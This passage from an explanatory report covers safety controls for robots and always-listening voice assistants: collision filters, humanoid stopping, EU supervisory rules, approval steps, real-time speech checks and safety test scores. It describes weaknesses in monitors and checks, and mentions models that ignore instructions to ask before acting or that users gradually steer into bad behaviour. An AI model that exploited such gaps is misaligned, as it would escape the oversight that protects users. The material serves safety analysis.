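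An older filter, which protects only the gripper, finished 68.1% of the tasks in the same benchmark but had a collision in 27% of runs, three times the newer filter's rate. The two filters completed about the same share of tasks without a collision. The extra protection reduced the number of tasks completed, and the right balance depends on how much harm a collision would do.

With the better filter, about one run in eleven still had a collision. A filter can't avoid an obstacle that the cameras never see, and an object can slip in the gripper after the filter has measured it. Some of the remaining collisions came from quirks of the simulator. Wilkinson and colleagues give a mathematical guarantee, but it holds only if the map shows obstacles at least as large as they are and the arm follows its commands closely. For the real arm, they report demonstrations but no success rate. In the longest,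 a person and a ball repeatedly got in the way while the robot twice moved a banana into a bowl, and *h* stayed positive throughout.

Agarwal states that the moving-obstacle version offers no guarantee. The system tracks the obstacle by following points in a camera image, assumes that the obstacle's height and shape stay the same, and updates its position only every fifth tick. When no command satisfies every condition, for example because the obstacle is already too close, the filter lets the policy's original command through. That may be acceptable in an experiment, but Simplex would instead switch to a controller that engineers have checked.

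The filter fails in one run in eleven, while the Siemens emergency stop has one dangerous failure in 15,000 years. These figures measure different things and can't fairly be compared directly, but they show why factories don't rely on filters alone. Ding and colleagues' robot also had a laser scanner that stopped it near obstacles, but they left the scanner out of their safety case because nobody had established how reliable it was.

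### Robots that fall when the power goes off

Cutting the power to a walking humanoid makes it fall, possibly onto the person who pressed the stop button. Safety standards for machinery are based on the assumption that a machine is safe once it has lost power, and Ding and colleagues call this mismatch the *fail-passive gap*.

A humanoid therefore has to keep its balance while it stops, and stopping too abruptly can make it fall. It can slow down quickly if both feet are on the ground, but in the middle of a step it must first put the other foot down in the right place. The Siemens robot took between 0.3 and 1.0 seconds to come to rest after receiving the command. Delays in the light curtain, the controller and the network bring the worst case to about 1.1 seconds. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 1.8 metres in that time, which is more than the shorter side of the robot's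 3-by-1.5-metre cell.

A bigger problem than reaction time is that a two-legged robot needs a working battery, sensors, computer and balancing policy to stand still without falling, and one of these may be what failed. The Siemens team could use established methods to calculate the reliability of everything outside the robot, but not of the robot's own response. Under Simplex, a simple, proven controller would take over the balancing, but balancing on two legs is not simple, and Figure, for example, used a neural network for it.

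Pressing the stop button on a humanoid robot is not always safe. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) trains a network to recognise the states from which a fixed stopping controller can bring the robot to a stable posture. If the robot leaves this set of states during a fast turn, it can no longer stop safely, so the monitor has to intervene before that happens.

*Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) trains a stopping policy and an estimator of whether it will work. When a robot can't stop without falling, for instance in mid-air during a run, a controlled fall can do less harm than trying to stay upright. In simulation, the system brought a Unitree G1 to a stable stand from 96.4% of 179,650 starting positions, which were taken from recorded human movements not used in training. That is impressive for such varied starts, but about one stop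 in 28 still failed, and a learned risk estimate isn't the kind of evidence that certifiers accept for a light curtain.

For now, the practical options are to limit a humanoid's walking speed, fence it in, or use wheels, as AgiBot did with its shop robots. IEEE (2025), the engineering association, found that most robot standards assume a machine that is fixed in place or stable when it stands still. ISO is drafting a standard for industrial robots that have to balance, ISO 25785-1, and a committee is reviewing the draft. Drafting began in July 2025 on a three-year schedule, according to *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* by Novanta, a company involved in the work, so the standard should arrive around mid-2028. It will cover industrial workplaces, not homes.

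### What the EU will require from January 2027

The EU's Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, according to EU-OSHA, the EU's agency for safety at work, so it will cover humanoids in factories about a year and a half before the standard for them is due. It excludes cars and most household appliances that fall under the EU's low-voltage rules. For other machines that act with some autonomy, the European Union turns several of the measures above into law:

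- The control system must not let the machine act beyond its "defined task and movement space".
- People must be able to correct the machine at all times.
- Neither the machine nor its operators may change its safety limits in a way that creates a hazard, even while the machine is learning.
- A machine that moves around by itself must work in an enclosed zone, detect people and obstacles nearby, or do both, depending on the risk.
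- Where relevant, such a machine must have a *supervisory function* that sends a remote supervisor information and alerts.

Like a hold-to-run switch, the supervisory function must be active for the machine to be able to operate, but the supervisor doesn't have to stand next to the machine or watch it constantly. The supervisor may only stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position. The machine must carry out its safety functions by itself even while the supervisor is giving orders, so a mistaken order can't switch them off. Elsewhere the regulation tells designers to avoid monitoring that requires long concentration, the kind of task on which Mackworth's observers did worse over time.

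The regulation requires a machine to cut the power to its motors after an ordinary stop, which would make a standing humanoid fall. It allows the power to stay on when the work requires it, provided that the machine monitors and maintains the stopped state. Alternatively, the robot could sit down before it cuts the power.

The "defined task" requirement may be harder to satisfy. An engineer can mark out a robot's movement space with a fence or a map, and can just as easily write down the task of a cooling controller or a welding arm. But a robot with a vision-language-action model accepts any sentence as an instruction, which is one of its selling points. A manufacturer could comply by defining a short list of tasks and blocking everything else, which would restore some of the content limits of an ordinary query. It could also define the task as "household work", but then the rule would restrict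 very little.

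## What limits an assistant that is always listening?

Developers can limit how long a voice assistant runs, what sound reaches it, what it remembers, and what it may do without a person's approval. The fences, brakes and force limits that keep a robot's movements within bounds don't apply, because a voice assistant has no moving parts.

### How long a session lasts

The simplest way to end a session is to set a maximum length. Unless the developer changes the settings, a voice session with Google's Gemini ends after 15 minutes, or 2 minutes with video, according to Google's *Session management with Live API*. OpenAI raised the limit for its older Realtime voice service from 30 minutes to 60, according to developer notes quoted in *Realtime API Session Timeout (Post GA)*, a thread on its forum. GPT-Live sessions also have a duration limit, but OpenAI's developer guide, *Managing GPT-Live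 sessions*, doesn't give the figure.

Firebase, Google's platform for app developers, attributes Google's session limits to the model's *context window*, so they have little to do with safety. The context window, the amount of input the model can work with at once, is 128,000 tokens. If a session fills the window just as it reaches its time limit, sound uses about 140 tokens a second, and sound with video about 1,070. Developers can remove the limit by turning on compression, which keeps the recent part of the conversation and discards the oldest. A user who relied on the 15-minute limit to end a forgotten call would then lose that protection.

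ChatGPT also limits total use. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Voice* gives Plus subscribers three hours of live conversation in any 24-hour period, and subscribers to the $100 Pro plan 15 hours. The $200 plan has no fixed limit. A conversation can continue while the phone is locked, so the user may have no on-screen reminder that it is still going.

Closing a session after a silence would end a forgotten call sooner. OpenAI leaves this to developers who build on GPT-Live. It recommends a timeout that takes account of sound, the assistant's own speech and the user's activity in the app, and that allows for pauses to read or think. Muting the microphone doesn't end the session, and the model can go on talking. OpenAI's *GPT-Live 1* lists a price of $0.05 a minute, so a forgotten session left open would cost the developer $3 an hour, or $72 a day.

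An always-listening assistant stops at a time limit instead of at the end of a query, but the limit applies only to the conversation. OpenAI says that if ChatGPT is still working on a document when the user hangs up, the work can continue in text.

### What sound reaches the model

A closed session can't receive audio, so something has to open the next one. OpenAI suggests a button, a push-to-talk control, or a wake word. It also describes a program on the device that keeps the microphone on and listens for any speech. When the program detects speech, it stores the first words while the connection opens and then sends them, so the model doesn't miss the beginning of the request.

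With a button, a person starts the computation, as with a query. With a wake word or speech detection, a program guesses when to start. Speech detection protects privacy less well than a wake word because a television would trigger it at once, but sets off a wake word only occasionally.

Visible signs show when a microphone or camera is on. Smart speakers light up, and an iPhone shows an orange dot while an app uses the microphone and a green one while it uses the camera. These signs suit short sessions, but in an all-day session the dot stays on and doesn't show whether the assistant is about to answer a remark meant for somebody else.

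Muting the microphone keeps sound from the model, but the developer may still receive it. OpenAI's *Control a GPT-Live session from your server* explains that a developer's server can receive copies of the sound from a call, which the service makes before it applies the mute. An app that promises privacy when muted therefore also has to stop recording on the phone.

Users can also begin a ChatGPT call with "Wait until I ask you to respond", but the model has to apply that instruction correctly at every moment of the call. OpenAI warns that a long pause or background speech may still set off a reply. The company designed ChatGPT's voice mainly for one person at a time, and it may answer people who are talking to each other.

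An assistant can't notice events that its inputs don't capture. GPT-Live takes in sound and text but not video. ChatGPT users who want to share live video or their screen need the older Advanced voice mode, which OpenAI will retire on 11 December 2026. Unless OpenAI adds video to the new mode by then, ChatGPT's voice mode won't be able to watch a pan of water.

### What the assistant remembers

A model that computes each output from the whole conversation must store more data every second, even during silence. Thinking Machines lists very long sessions as a weakness of its model for this reason.

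GPT-Live handles its limited context window by replacing the voice model during the call. Software summarises older parts of the conversation while it continues. When instructions, speech and silence fill more than 90% of the 128,000-token window, OpenAI's server starts a fresh copy of the model within the same session. The new copy receives the developer's original instructions and at most 8,192 tokens of history, made up of recent messages and, if it is ready, the summary.

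If a user said "tell me if I start repeating myself" two hours earlier, the assistant can now follow that request only if the summary includes it. OpenAI advises developers to store important facts, confirmed actions and task state in their own software, outside the model, as Li and colleagues did with a camera model's active requests. OpenAI promises to carry over the instructions from the start of the session, but makes no such promise for those a developer adds later, such as a correction after an unsafe remark.

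Developers also choose what to keep after a call ends. By default, OpenAI doesn't save a GPT-Live session for reuse. If a developer turns storage on, a recording stays available for 30 days, and a new session can start from it with the old conversation and instructions. Google lets software resume a Gemini session for up to two hours after it ends. In ChatGPT, the transcript goes into the user's chat history, and OpenAI keeps the audio clips for 30 days. The live voice can also use ChatGPT's memory feature, which carries information between chats.

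Bengio and colleagues want a fresh instance for every query, and starting each session with no history applies the same idea to a whole call. If the assistant has misunderstood something, or a user has gradually talked it into bad behaviour, the effect on the model ends with the call. Restoring old conversations weakens this limit. Without them, however, the assistant also forgets useful facts, so somebody who mentioned a nut allergy on Monday would have to mention it again before asking for a recipe on Tuesday.

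### Asking before acting

GPT-Live relies on a second model, which OpenAI calls the *backend*, for searches and longer reasoning. The backend can also book and buy things. According to OpenAI's system card, the voice model can't run code and has little access to tools of its own. It chooses when to hand work to the backend, and the developer's application checks permissions, asks the user for any confirmation and runs the developer's own functions. LiveKit, whose software connects voice models to apps, notes that the voice model doesn't see the list of tools.

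Suppose a user says, "Order more of that coffee."

1. The voice model hands the request to the backend model and keeps talking.
2. The backend model finds the product and selects a tool that can place the order. If the tool belongs to an outside service, the backend can issue a formal approval request.
3. The application shows the order to the user, who approves or declines it.
4. The application returns the decision and instructs the backend to resume. Until it does both, OpenAI says, the backend stays where it is.

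The third step restores the fourth job of a query, because a person sees the proposal before it takes effect. It also causes little disruption, since the user can take a minute to read the order while the conversation continues.

ChatGPT accepts these approvals only on the screen, and OpenAI says it doesn't support spoken approval. A voice model can mishear, and a "yes" in the room may come from a child, a television or a guest answering a different question, whereas a tap is much harder to produce by accident. The screen requirement is inconvenient, though, for someone who is driving or kneading dough.

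Developers decide how strict the approval is. LiveKit's sample instructions for a furniture shop's assistant include the sentence "Ask before taking any external action." A model may not follow such an instruction, so OpenAI tells developers to enforce permissions and confirmations in their application's code. OpenAI's sample code for connecting GPT-Live to its coding agent, Codex, sets approvals to "never", which is reasonable because it also restricts the agent to reading files. A developer who copied only the approval setting could let the agent change files without asking.

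Interrupting the assistant's speech also does not by itself stop work already handed to the backend. If the user interrupts with "no, Thursday", the voice model may stop talking at once, but the backend keeps booking Friday until the application intervenes. OpenAI advises developers to discard results for the outdated request, to confirm that a cancellation has succeeded before the assistant announces it, and to check whether a booking that appeared to fail actually went through before trying again.

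### Checking speech while it plays

The handover covers purchases and messages but not the assistant's own words, which can do harm without any tool. During a call, OpenAI checks what the user says and what the model generates. If a check detects something potentially unsafe, the system can steer or interrupt the response, play a spoken safety message, or show sources of support as text. In higher-risk cases, it can end the conversation. For developers, moderation either cuts off the rest of what the assistant is saying or ends the session.

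Developers can add their own checks. Their server follows the transcript as it arrives, and a small, fast model looks for unsupported claims or forbidden subjects. If it finds one, the server blocks any related action and sends the voice model a corrective instruction. But OpenAI notes that the instruction "cannot retract audio the caller has already heard".

People speak at roughly 150 words a minute, or 2.5 words a second. At that rate, if a check on the assistant's speech takes two seconds to transcribe a phrase, judge it and stop the audio, the user hears five more words, which is enough to state a wrong dose of medicine.

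Alternatively, the developer's software can hold back each stretch of speech until it passes the check, as a safety monitor does with a robot's commands, and discard it if the check fails or takes too long. This restores a review before the output takes effect, by a program instead of a person, but it delays the reply. Holding speech for one second would raise the delay of Thinking Machines' model from 0.40 to 1.40 seconds, longer than the 1.18 seconds of the turn-based GPT-Realtime-2 at its fastest.

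Holding speech back has two further weaknesses. First, a pause may come in the middle of an answer, so a check can approve a harmless first part before the model has generated the rest. Second, the discarded words stay in the model's record of the conversation. LiveKit warns that the model has no information about what the user heard, and may refer to words that never reached them.

### What the tests measured

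OpenAI's July 2026 system card compares GPT-Live-1 with the model behind the earlier Advanced Voice Mode on two tests. The first uses recordings from users who had agreed to share them, selected from cases that OpenAI's existing voice models had not handled ideally. The second uses difficult requests that OpenAI wrote based on its safety policies and converted to speech. Higher scores are better, and the maximum is 1.00.

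| Subject | Real requests: earlier model | Real requests: GPT-Live-1 | Written requests: earlier model | Written requests: GPT-Live-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| Illicit behaviour | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| Mental health | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Personal data | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Self-harm | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
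| Hate | n/a | n/a | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Gore | n/a | n/a | 0.61 | 0.97 |

GPT-Live-1 did as well or better on everything except real requests involving emotional reliance, where a user comes to depend on the assistant for comfort or company. Its score there fell from 0.88 to 0.82. The smaller GPT-Live-1 mini fell from 0.97 to 0.95 on real requests about sexual content. OpenAI says neither drop is statistically significant, so chance could explain both. It doesn't give the number of requests behind each score, so readers can't tell how large a drop the test could have detected.

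The test cases also favor the new models because they are requests that an old model handled badly. Almost any replacement will tend to look better on them, including one that is equally good overall but fails on different requests. The score for emotional reliance fell despite this bias, so the drop is worth watching even if it is due to chance. On the written requests, that score improved from 0.72 to 0.91, but OpenAI points out that good results there may not carry over to real requests, which often come with longer histories and persistent attempts to steer the model. Emotional reliance in particular can grow over weeks of calls in which no single sentence would trigger a check.

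These scores measure the models' responses, not the checks that run during a call. OpenAI also had people inside and outside the company try to provoke bad behaviour with childlike voices, scams and distorted sound, but with the system-level checks switched off. The card reports no results for the checks themselves. According to OpenAI's *Deployment safety*, ChatGPT has since moved to GPT-Live-1.1, which has its own system card, so the July scores describe the previous model.

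Thinking Machines concentrated on training the model itself to stay safe over a long conversation. It used synthetic speech to create examples of refusals that sound natural when spoken and of harmless requests that the model shouldn't refuse. It then had an automated system press the model over many spoken turns, and trained it on refusals from those exchanges so that it would behave in speech much as it does in text. This training addresses attempts to steer the model gradually, which a test of single requests would miss. But the only safety result the company published is a 99.0% refusal rate on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, which it gave the model as text. Competing voice models scored between 98% and 100% on the same test, so the results are little help in judging which model is safer in an hour-long call.

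Neither company reports how much of a harmful answer people hear before a check cuts it off. A useful evaluation would measure how many words the assistant speaks from the first harmful one until the audio stops, and how often the checks interrupt harmless speech. A check that runs every second of a long call has the same trade-off between false alarms and misses as a camera model monitoring a stove.

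The companies also don't report how people behave around a device that may speak at any time. People might talk less freely at home, or tap "approve" without reading after many routine coffee orders. Such habits take time to form, as they did for the drivers who were lent lane-keeping cars, so OpenAI's short comparison conversations wouldn't have revealed them.
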